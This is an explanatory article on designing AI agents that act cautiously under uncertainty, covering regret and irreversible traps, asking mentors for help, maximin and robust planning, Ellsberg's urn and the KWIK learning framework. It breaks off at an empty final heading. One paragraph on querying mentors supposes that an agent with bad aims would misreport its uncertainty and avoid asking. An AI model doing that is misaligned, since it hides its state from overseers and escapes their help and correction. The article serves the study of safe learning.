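# Designing agents that act cautiously when uncertain

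## What it means for an agent to hold back, and why learning needs it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes actions, observes what follows and receives some signal of how well it is doing. A learning agent starts with an incomplete picture of its surroundings and fills it in from experience, which for most learning algorithms means trying things and keeping what works. A cautious agent does the same except when it does not know enough to act well. It then holds back by declining to answer, asking a person, falling back on an action its designers know to be safe, or taking the option that does best if the worst of its guesses is true.

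Researchers study this behaviour mainly because some mistakes are permanent. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Yet they note that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error.

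### Basic terms

The example of a rover at a junction can help define the terms. One path leads to a field station, where the rover can do useful work for as long as it runs. The other leads into a pit of soft sand, and the rover cannot climb out. It can go left, go right or wait.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of an environment as states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here the states are the junction, the station and the pit. The rover earns a reward of 1 for each step at the station and 0 anywhere else. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation. For example, "always go left" and "toss a coin at the junction" are both policies.

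Regret is how much worse an agent does than a comparison policy, which in this section is the best policy for the environment unless another is named. Over T steps, the best policy drives straight to the station and collects T (counting the step of arrival). A rover in the pit collects nothing, so its regret is T. Theorists want regret to be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average per step goes to zero. Regret of 10√T is sublinear, averaging 0.1 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after a million. If regret is T/4, the rover keeps losing an average of a quarter of a unit per step, however long it runs.

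The rover's uncertainty about which path is which is epistemic, meaning that more information, such as a map, could remove it. If its wheels slip at random on one step in ten, a map can't remove that uncertainty, because the chance is in the world itself. An agent that reasons by Bayes' rule expresses its epistemic uncertainty as a posterior, the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses after updating on what it has observed. Suppose the rover starts at even odds and its camera then picks up wheel tracks on the left path, which are three times as likely if the station is that way. Its posterior for "the station is on the left" rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Going left is now the better choice, with an expected regret of T/4, which is half what it was before but still linear in T.

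### The Heaven or Hell problem

Without the camera, the rover can learn only by driving. It could be in either of two environments, which are identical except that the left path leads to the station in one and the right path does in the other. No algorithm has sublinear regret in both.

The proof starts from the fact that the rover observes exactly the same things in both environments until it leaves the junction. Any algorithm, randomised or not, therefore behaves the same way in both up to that moment. Let p be the probability that the rover takes the left path within T steps, and q the probability that it takes the right one. The rover never returns to the junction, so p + q is at most 1. When the station is on the left, the rover collects at most pT on average, so its regret is at least (1 − p)T. When the station is on the right, its regret is at least (1 − q)T. These two regrets sum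 to at least T, so one of them is at least T/2.

The coin-tosser suffers T/2 in each environment, while a rover that waits forever suffers T in each. Holding back does not help an agent that learns nothing in the meantime.

An early version of this argument appears in Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), in a "Heaven&Hell" example where the agent's first output decides whether all future rewards are 1 or 0. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a variant in which the agent starts in a good state. One action gives a reward of 1 every round, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. Kosoy calls the bad state a trap because reaching it makes regret grow linearly. An agent that enters a trap can never recover the lost long-run reward.

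There is also an exact test for whether an environment contains traps. The optimal gain of a state is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can achieve from that state. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines an MDP as recoverable if the optimal gain is the same from every state. The rover's MDP is not recoverable, because the optimal gain is 1 at the junction and the station but 0 in the pit. A recoverable MDP can still allow irreversible changes, such as the rover flattening a plant, as long as they don't affect the optimal gain.

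Such traps are common. In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) contrast communicating MDPs with the general "multichain" case. In a communicating MDP, every state is reachable from every other, so an agent can always undo a mistake. In a multichain MDP, the agent may end up permanently in one region of the state space, like a machine that descends a slope too steep to climb again. Yu and Heidt argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is multichain. Moldovan and Abbeel argued in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most physical systems would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent.

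### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

Algorithms with proven sublinear regret do exist, in large numbers. They escape the argument above because their designers assume away one of its ingredients.

The most common assumption is that every error is recoverable. In bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options and its choices do not change the situation, bounded rewards are enough because they limit the loss from any single choice. MDPs are usually assumed to be communicating, which means that every state can be reached from every other. The bounds then depend on the MDP's diameter, the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect. An optimistic algorithm treats each unvisited state as if it gave the maximum reward, so the agent goes there to find out. This strategy works in a communicating MDP because the agent loses only time if it is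 wrong. At the rover's junction, the same strategy picks an unexplored path and has an even chance of getting the rover stuck in the sand.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) presents an optimistic algorithm, TUCRL, whose regret grows roughly as √T even in multichain MDPs. It addresses the problem that a designer's list of states often includes some that the agent can never reach, such as a wall in the video game Breakout with a hole in its middle and every other brick in place. Ordinary optimistic algorithms waste unlimited time trying to reach these states. But the result still relies on the assumption that, from every state it can reach, the agent can get back to where it started. The rover's junction violates this assumption.

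Some guarantees instead assume that someone resets the agent. If a technician carries the rover back to the junction every H steps, it can try the left path once, lose at most H, and know the answer from then on. Kosoy comments that such "episodic" guarantees allow numerous fatal mistakes during training. That may be fine in a simulator, but it doesn't help with a spacecraft or a surgical patient unless the simulation captures everything that matters about the real thing.

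The last device redefines failure by comparing the agent with the best possible policy from its present position, rather than with a policy that acted well from the start. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two such criteria. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, the gap between the best value achievable from the current history and the value of the agent's own policy goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero on average over time, which allows the agent to keep exploring occasionally forever.

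Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that, under this criterion, an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), give the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and still meets the criterion. Hutter's 2000 paper had proposed counting the fatal first choice as a single error instead of a loss of T, because it is unfair to blame an agent heavily for a decision it had too little information to get right. For the same reason, the criterion is a reasonable measure of whether an agent has learned. But it leaves out the main consideration in deciding whether to switch the agent on, which is whether it will avoid fatal mistakes.

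### Curiosity and the asymptotically optimal agent

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent cannot satisfy even the weaker criterion while avoiding danger.

The setting is far more general than an MDP. An environment is any computable probability distribution over observations and rewards given the history so far, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no resets. The agent must be asymptotically optimal in all such environments. The only assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action has a value that approaches 1. This means the agent can never secure near-maximal reward forever, though it may receive maximal reward at some moments.

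For any event, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that, after some point, there are no longer endlessly recurring, recognisable opportunities at which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is either eventually destroyed or ends up in a condition where nothing it could do would give it even a small chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly reach that condition without losing most of its ability to act, though they concede that the word would be odd for a program that only plays chess. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, with "endlessly recurring" strengthened to "recurring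 with positive frequency".

The core of the proof is a lemma that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it carries out some plan a thousand times in a recurring kind of situation and then never again. We can construct a second environment that matches the true one exactly until the plan has run 1,001 times, then pays maximal reward forever. Since the agent never makes the extra attempt, its experience and behaviour are the same in both environments. In the second environment, it could have attained a value of 1 each time the situation recurred, but its actual value stayed below 1 by the No Heaven assumption, so it was not optimal there. This is a contradiction, because the second environment is computable and therefore belongs to the class in which the agent had to be optimal.

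If each attempt at a dangerous plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in a thousand, the chance of surviving ten thousand attempts is at most about 0.005 per cent. By the lemma, there are infinitely many attempts, so the chance of surviving them all is zero.

The second environment in the proof, where something that failed a thousand times leads to paradise on the 1,001st attempt, is contrived. An agent that could rule out such environments in advance would escape the theorem, but it would need prior knowledge to do so, and the theorem is about agents that have none. The result also applies to agents that researchers have already defined. Cohen and colleagues review three: a version of Thompson sampling, which acts on hypotheses drawn from the posterior, and two information-seeking agents, BayesExp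 and Inq. They find that all three explore until they are destroyed or incapacitated.

AIXI, Hutter's purely Bayesian theoretical agent, weighs all computable environments and maximises expected reward. It is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 forever after, but the agent assigns probability 1/2 to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore early. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, its posterior probability that the reward will never become 1 rises to 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries action 1 again. Cohen and colleagues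 regard this as reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world.

Bayes' rule alone does not determine whether caution is wise, because the answer also depends on the prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter take an arbitrary Bayes-optimal agent, look at its first action, and construct an environment where that action leads to the minimum reward forever and every other action leads to the maximum. Under a prior that puts most of its weight on this environment, the agent's policy is about as bad as possible. They also show that every computable policy, even one that always does nothing, is nearly optimal under some prior.

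### Prior knowledge and outside help

If errors can be permanent, nobody resets the agent, and its performance counts from the first step, the agent has to get the information it lacks from somewhere other than its own trials. Kosoy concludes that the problem cannot be overcome without prior knowledge of the environment. People often have that knowledge, at least for tasks that people can do. They can provide it in a formal specification written in advance, or by taking part while the agent learns. Plaut and colleagues group the literature similarly, mainly under recoverable errors, prior knowledge and external help.

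Some work gives the agent the exact safety constraint in advance, so it has no dangers left to discover. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) assumes much less. On each round, the agent sees an input and either commits, by running a policy it learned earlier, or abstains for a guaranteed reward of 0. It knows that committing is beneficial at one familiar reference point and that the reward for committing changes with distance from that point at a rate of at most L. That reward has no lower bound.

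Two impossibility theorems show when caution is necessary and when it is not enough in this model. The first applies when the average distance of an input is infinite, as it is for some heavy-tailed distributions. Then, for some reward function, any algorithm that commits on its first step regardless of the input has infinite expected regret from that step alone. In the second, every input lies at distance T. The reward for committing is either 1 on all of them or 1 − LT on all of them, and the agent cannot tell which without committing. Liaw and Plaut average over the two possibilities, much as in the Heaven or Hell proof. An agent that ever commits loses (LT − 1)/2 on average and one that never commits loses T/2, so every algorithm's regret grows linearly. Between these extremes, when inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, they prove that a cautious algorithm can achieve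 sublinear regret.

Outside help usually means a mentor, which is a person or known-safe policy that the agent can consult. If the mentor knows the way, one question at the junction brings the rover's regret to zero. When the mentor is fallible, regret is naturally measured against the mentor's own policy. Kosoy proves sublinear regret bounds for agents of this general type, as do Plaut and colleagues. But the mentor has to be available to answer, and Liaw and Plaut point out that giving each system a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of deployed systems grows.

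### Noticing uncertainty and acting on it

Every such design must specify how the agent detects that it does not know something, and what it does then. Amodei and colleagues treated these as separate problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They knew of methods for acting conservatively, but of no work combining them with methods for detecting when a situation was beyond a model's competence. Plaut organises the research agenda in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* around the same division.

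Detection is hard partly because data can leave a question open without any visible sign. Plaut's example is a robot that learns to make coffee on a surface that only ever holds mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase in the way. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, given everything the robot saw in training. To act well, the robot has to recognize that the situation is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those it was trained on or has seen so far. Some designs do this by measuring the distance to the nearest familiar state, some by checking whether the hypotheses that still have weight in the posterior disagree, and some by estimating the probability that the next reward will fall below a threshold. A detector that fires too often wastes the mentor's time or forgoes reward, and one that fires too rarely lets the agent enter the trap. The kind of uncertainty matters too, since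 an agent gains nothing by waiting until it can predict a fair coin toss.

An uncertain agent can abstain by declining to predict or act, or by taking a fallback action known to be safe. This assumes that a safe fallback exists, but doing nothing is not safe for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. The agent may also learn nothing by abstaining. In Liaw and Plaut's model, an agent that abstains never finds out what reward it would have received by committing.

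The agent can query, or ask the mentor, who then shows or takes the action. This avoids the danger and gives the agent information, but Amodei and colleagues note that there may not be time to ask in an emergency, and that in complex tasks it may be unclear what to ask. A stronger objection is that an agent with bad aims would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut accepts that this is probably true, but answers that the method belongs in training, where designers can give the agent a reason to ask by making it uncertain about its own objective. The method is not meant to catch an agent that is already misaligned.

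The agent can instead choose robustly, by taking the action whose worst-case reward is highest across the environments it considers possible. Suppose the rover has a third path, a gravel track that gives a reward of 0.3 per step wherever the station is. Going left or right has a worst-case reward of 0, so the rover takes the track. It doesn't need a mentor to do this, but it never learns where the station is.

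## Choosing by the worst case: maximin rules and robust planning

The rover took the gravel track because it had the best worst case. This way of choosing is called the worst-case (maximin) rule. Statisticians and economists studied it long before anyone built it into a learning agent, and a bet on coloured balls is still the easiest way to see how it works.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. In the version on EconPort, an economics teaching site, a winning bet pays $100 and a losing bet pays nothing. A player first chooses between betting on red and betting on black, then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". Many people choose red first and "black or yellow" second.

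No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black must think red more likely than black. In the second choice, yellow wins under both options, so someone who prefers "black or yellow" must think black more likely than red. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and do not want to follow the standard theory.

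The maximin rule reproduces their choices. The player's candidate models are the possible contents of the urn, with anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, and each model gives every bet an expected payoff.

| Bet | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

A player who compares the lowest expected payoffs bets on red in the first choice and on "black or yellow" in the second. The rule does not penalise risk when the odds are known. A bet on red loses two times in three, but the player knows those odds, so its worst-case expected payoff is the same as its expected payoff.

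The choices also fit a milder rule. Ellsberg's model drew on a criterion from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which scores an action by a weighted average of its highest and lowest expected payoffs. Any weight below one half on the highest expected payoff gives the same two choices. The urn choices are therefore evidence that people give more weight to the worst case, but not that they consider only the worst case.

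### Maxmin expected utility

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed an early form of the rule in 1950. When an experimenter has no prior probabilities to work with, Wald thought it generally reasonable to minimise the largest expected loss. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule a foundation in preferences. An "act" assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, as a bet assigns a payout to each colour. Their rule values an act f at

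J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where u is the utility of an outcome and C is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that C contains every weighted average of its members.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences follow this formula for some u and C exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are common to most theories of choice: the person can rank all acts consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an act that does at least as well in every state ranks at least as high. The other two concern hedging.

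Under the independence axiom of standard expected utility theory, a person who is indifferent between two acts should remain indifferent if a coin toss may replace either one with the same third act. The urn shows why a cautious player might not. A bet on black and a bet on yellow both have a worst case of $0. If a fair coin decides which bet the player holds, the chance of winning is exactly one third whatever the urn contains, because black and yellow together make up two thirds of the balls. The mixture is therefore worth $33.33, but under the standard axiom it could be worth no more than either bet alone.

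Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third act pays the same in every state, since a constant payment cannot hedge anything. They call this certainty-independence. Under their fifth axiom, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good acts is never worse than either. If the person also prefers at least one act to another, the preferences determine C uniquely.

The theorem doesn't determine how large C should be. An agent maximizes ordinary expected utility if C contains only one distribution, and judges each action solely by its worst possible outcome if C contains every distribution. Both agents satisfy all five axioms, so a designer needs some other basis for choosing the set. Among the designs in later sections, inverse reward design takes the worst case over reward functions, and a pessimistic Bayesian agent takes it over the models with the most posterior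 weight.

### Robust Markov decision processes

An agent that acts repeatedly needs a rule for choosing whole policies. According to Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) construct policies that allow for errors in the transition probabilities by planning for the worst case within some tolerance.

In a robust MDP, each state s and action a has a set P(s, a) of candidate distributions over the next state, instead of a single one. The best worst-case value V of each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

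V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ].

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent picks the best action, assuming that an opponent, usually called nature, then picks the worst distribution in the set. To solve the equation, a planner starts with all values at zero and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

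Suppose the rover is on ground where it can get stuck. At each step when it isn't stuck, it can either drive fast or crawl. Driving fast earns a reward of 1, but the rover is stuck at the next step with probability p. Crawling earns 0.5 and never gets it stuck. A stuck rover earns nothing and frees itself with probability q per step. Its engineers believe the ground is either sand, where p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, or clay, where p = 0.1 and q = 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9.

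With one step to go, driving fast has a value of 1 and crawling 0.5. With two steps to go, driving fast is still slightly better, at 1.45 against 1.40. With three or more, crawling is better (1.81 against 1.69 at three steps), so a robust planner with a long horizon crawls. As the horizon grows, the values converge to 5 for a moving rover and about 2.37 for a stuck one.

But the planner's worst case combines the high risk of getting stuck in sand with the low chance of getting out of clay, which the engineers consider impossible. Driving fast is worth 6.69 if the ground is sand throughout and 6.79 if it is clay throughout, and both values are higher than the value of crawling.

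The calculation assumed rectangularity, which means that the worst-case model can be selected separately at each state. This allows the planner to work on one state at a time, but the agent may give up reward to guard against combinations that no candidate model contains. The assumption is reasonable when the uncertainties at different states are unrelated, but it fits poorly here because they have a common cause.

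### The cost of pessimism

Robust MDPs assume the worst case over models but still average over the chance outcomes within each model. Heger's Q̂-learning (1994) also assumes the worst case over chance outcomes. It maximises the lowest return that could occur in a known MDP, so it treats a one-in-a-million chance of disaster the same as a certain disaster.

This can make the agent reckless. Suppose crawling also has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the rover stuck, and a stuck rover might never get free. The lowest possible return from crawling is then 0.5, one step's reward followed by nothing, while the lowest possible return from driving fast is 1. The agent drives fast because its rule compares only these lowest returns, without accounting for how likely they are.

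Cohen and Hutter report that Gaskett (2003) found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good in experiments. Gaskett's alternative values an action by assuming that, at each future step, the agent will take the worst action with some probability β and the best action otherwise. The learning update replaces the best next value with (1 − β) times the best next value plus β times the worst. This resembles Hurwicz's compromise, and it leaves the designer to choose β.

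*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measures both the benefits and the drawbacks of choosing by the worst case. An agent chooses between two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another that gives it with probability 0.3. In a safe world, the agent only has to learn which arm is which. In a risky world, the arm with the higher probability also occasionally gives −1000. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability that the world is risky. The worst-case agent considers both kinds of world possible without assigning them probabilities, though it does assign probabilities to which arm is which. The paper measures regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

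| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the worst-case agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. An agent that pulls the worse arm 99 times has a regret of 39.6. The comparison leaves out a Bayesian agent with a moderate prior, such as 50%, which would probably also have avoided an arm that can lose 1,000.

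In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the worst-case agent learns nothing. One arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, however often the first has paid out. They defend this choice by pointing out that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payout, and that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose the same arm.

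Cohen and Hutter raise a different problem, which is how the agent gets its set of models. Robust planning requires transition probabilities that are approximately known everywhere. To learn them by exploring, an agent must observe every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. For example, the rover would have to get stuck in clay to learn how hard it is to escape.

Engineers could supply the set from physics or from tests on another rover, using the kind of prior knowledge discussed in the previous section. Alternatively, the set could stay as wide as possible wherever the agent has not been. Every unfamiliar action would then have a terrible worst case, so the agent would keep to familiar ones.

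### Changing plans and refusing information

The main philosophical objection is that maximin choices look sensible only until new information arrives. Al-Najjar and Weinstein develop this objection in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), published in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. Their urn has 120 balls in the same proportions as Ellsberg's, so this section uses the 90-ball urn and $100 stakes.

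Suppose the player will win $100 if the ball is yellow, and must also bet on either red or black. This is the same as choosing between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so the player plans to bet on black. Before the player commits, someone looks at the ball and announces that it is not yellow.

The natural way to update a set of probabilities is to apply Bayes' rule to each member. The probability of red is now between 1/3, if the urn had 60 black balls, and 1, if it had none. The probability of black is between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case expected payoff is $33.33 for red and $0 for black, so the player switches to red. Theorists call this dynamic inconsistency because the player abandons the plan after hearing something the plan had already allowed for.

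A player who does not foresee the switch can lose money for certain. Suppose the player can either take a free bet on "red or yellow" or pay $1 to choose between red and black after the announcement. The player pays, intending to bet on black, and then switches to red. The player ends up with the same "red or yellow" bet that was free, and is a dollar worse off whichever ball comes out.

A player who foresees the switch would rather not hear the announcement. Betting on "black or yellow" has a worst case of $66.67 without the announcement and $33.33 with it, so the player would pay up to $33.33 to avoid hearing it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider a choice rational only if a person would stand by it after seeing it analysed, and they think people would be embarrassed both by switching bets and by paying to remain ignorant.

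Several economists have tried to defend the rule. According to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi recommends predicting one's later choices and planning backwards from them. This avoids the lost dollar but does not remove the aversion to information. A smoker who throws away cigarettes also restricts a later self, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the smoker cannot reason away a craving, whereas a player can correct faulty reasoning about an urn.

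Hanany and Klibanoff instead change the updating so that the player keeps to the original plan of betting on black. After hearing "not yellow", the player discards the probabilities that would upset the plan, those that initially gave black less than a 1/6 chance. Black is then no worse than red. If yellow had paid nothing, the original plan would have been to bet on red, and the player would not have needed to discard anything. The player's beliefs after the announcement therefore depend on what yellow would have paid, even though yellow is now impossible. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting sunk costs affect a decision. A player who paid $30 earlier to add the yellow payout bets on black, and one who did not bets on red, though the same prizes are now at stake.

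The agent built by Aryal and colleagues has this dependence by design. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents whose models of the world are incomplete. When an observation rules out part of the future, the update adds the expected value of that part to the model's score as a fixed offset. If the urn's 90 balls include x black and 60 − x yellow ones, the yellow payout contributes 100(60 − x)/90 dollars to the offset. Betting on black adds 100x/90 dollars, for a total of $66.67 whatever x is. Betting on red adds $33.33, for a total that is at worst $33.33, when x is 60, so the agent keeps to its plan and bets on black.

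Epstein and Schneider's solution is to restrict the set. They showed that updating each member by Bayes' rule never causes a reversal if the set is rectangular, in a sense closely related to the one for robust MDPs. A set is rectangular if combining the probability of each possible announcement from one member with the probabilities after the announcement from another always gives a member of the set. The set for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular. Combining "one third of the balls are not yellow" from one possible urn with "one third of the non-yellow balls are red" from another makes the probability of red 1/9, but it is known to be 1/3.

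Enlarging the set can make it pass, but the larger set includes an urn in which every ball is red. "Black or yellow" now has a worst case of $0, so the player plans to bet on red from the start. The plan is consistent only because the player no longer uses the one certain fact, that 30 of the balls are red. The rover's planner also discarded known information when it guarded against ground with the worst features of both sand and clay. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not exclude ordinary kinds of information because they cause trouble.

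The objection succeeds against separately updating each probability in an arbitrary set, but it is weaker against an agent that keeps to its plan. A designer who chooses a complete policy in advance wants its worst-case guarantee to last, and the player who switches to red cuts that guarantee from $66.67 to $33.33. Counting the yellow payout even after it has become impossible preserves the guarantee. Someone who thinks that only outcomes that are still possible should matter will still find this irrational, and the calculations do not settle that disagreement.

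Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer another explanation for Ellsberg's finding. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet can often manipulate the odds, so it is rational to be wary. People carry this habit over to an urn that nobody is manipulating. On this view, worst-case choice makes sense when there really is an opponent who can manipulate the odds.

### Learning with sets of probabilities

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) shows that an agent can learn even when part of its environment behaves like an opponent. In one example, a household robot can use fixed probabilities to describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but it can describe how people react to it only with a set of probabilities.

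On each round, the agent chooses an action, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each of its models assigns to every action a convex set of distributions over observations. The actual distribution can be any member of the set, can change from round to round, and can depend on everything that has happened so far. A model is true if the actual distribution always lies within the set it assigns to the chosen action. Assuming that one of the agent's models is true is a much weaker form of realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, because a model does not have to predict everything.

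Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the maximin value of a true model, which is the best average reward that any action guarantees under that model. Several models can be true at once. Suppose an arm's average reward is at least 0.3 according to one true model and at least 0.7 according to another. An agent with sublinear regret against every true model must then have a long-run average reward of at least 0.7. Such an agent plans for the worst case within each model but uses evidence to decide between models, so it can benefit from a favourable world that one of its models describes.

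The learning algorithm has two parts. The first forecasts outcomes using a simulated prediction market, in which each model has a bettor who makes money if the model is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can profit indefinitely, so the forecasts cannot keep conflicting with a true model.

Another bettor, a pessimistic one, makes money when the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm needs this bettor because a forecast can agree with a true model and still be too high. If a model specifies only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 never conflicts with it, even if the reward is always 0.8. The second part of the algorithm chooses actions at random, with probabilities that limit regret under the models the agent cannot yet distinguish from its forecast.

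For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, Appel and Kosoy prove a maximin regret bound of about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. They use maximin regret because, for some robust MDPs, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. However, the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states.

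The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve regret of order √T. Their result for robust MDPs also relies on every episode restarting from the same state. In the general setting, a model's guarantee for each action is the same on every round, so no mistake can remove it. The rover's original junction has neither restarts nor fixed guarantees, so these bounds do not apply there.

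## A learner that says "I don't know": the KWIK framework

An agent that guards against the worst case only where its model is uncertain must be able to identify where the model is uncertain. In the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework, a learner does this by either giving an accurate answer or saying "I don't know", and it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drew the idea from several reinforcement-learning algorithms that already separated what they had learned accurately from what they had not.

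### The protocol

The learner tries to predict an unknown function h*, which assigns an output to each input. It starts with a class H of hypotheses, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The framework assumes that h* is in H, which is called realizability.

1. An adversary secretly picks h* from H.
2. At each step, the adversary picks any input x and shows it to the learner.
3. The learner predicts the output or answers "I don't know", which the literature writes as ⊥.
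4. If the learner predicts, its prediction must be within ε of h*(x). One worse prediction makes the whole run a failure.
5. If the learner answers "I don't know", it sees the correct output or a noisy observation of it.

A KWIK algorithm must fail with probability at most δ. It must also keep the number of "I don't know" answers below a bound B(ε, δ), however long the run lasts. The learner receives a label after each of these answers, unlike in settings where it is penalized for abstaining and learns nothing from it.

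Li and colleagues wanted a learner that predicts accurately even when its inputs don't come from one fixed distribution, because an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. For example, a rover that turns left meets different ground from one that turns right. Each of two older frameworks meets only part of this requirement. In "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the learner studies labelled examples and then has to predict accurately, but all inputs come from one fixed distribution. In mistake-bound learning, an adversary picks the inputs, but the learner may make a limited number of mistakes.

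### Why a good fit can be a bad guide

In an example by Li and colleagues, an agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal, each time taking one of three paths. It knows three features of every edge, or stretch of road. An edge's cost is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights, [1, 2, 0], are hidden from the agent. All three paths share their first four edges and then divide. Each shared edge has features [1, 1, 1], so it costs 1 + 2 + 0 = 3.

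| Path | Remaining edges | True cost | Cost under fitted weights [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

The agent first takes the middle path, which has the fewest edges, and observes four costs of 3 and one of 1. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit these observations perfectly. They also predict that the middle path has the lowest total cost, so an agent that trusts them takes it again, observes the same costs and has no reason to revise its weights. It incurs a cost of 13 on every trip and never discovers the path with a cost of 12.

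A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from the observations, whatever the weights are. The features [0, 1, 1] equal [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so an edge with those features must cost 3 − 1 = 2, and the bottom path must cost 14. But no combination of the observed features gives [0, 0, 1], so the learner answers "I don't know" for the edges on the top path.

The agent assumes the unknown cost is zero and tries the top path on its second trip. It finds that the cost is zero, which is enough to solve for all three weights, and it takes the top path from then on. With d features, every trip either follows a cheapest path or reveals a cost that the agent could not have calculated from earlier ones. The second kind of trip can happen at most d times.

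### Ruling out hypotheses

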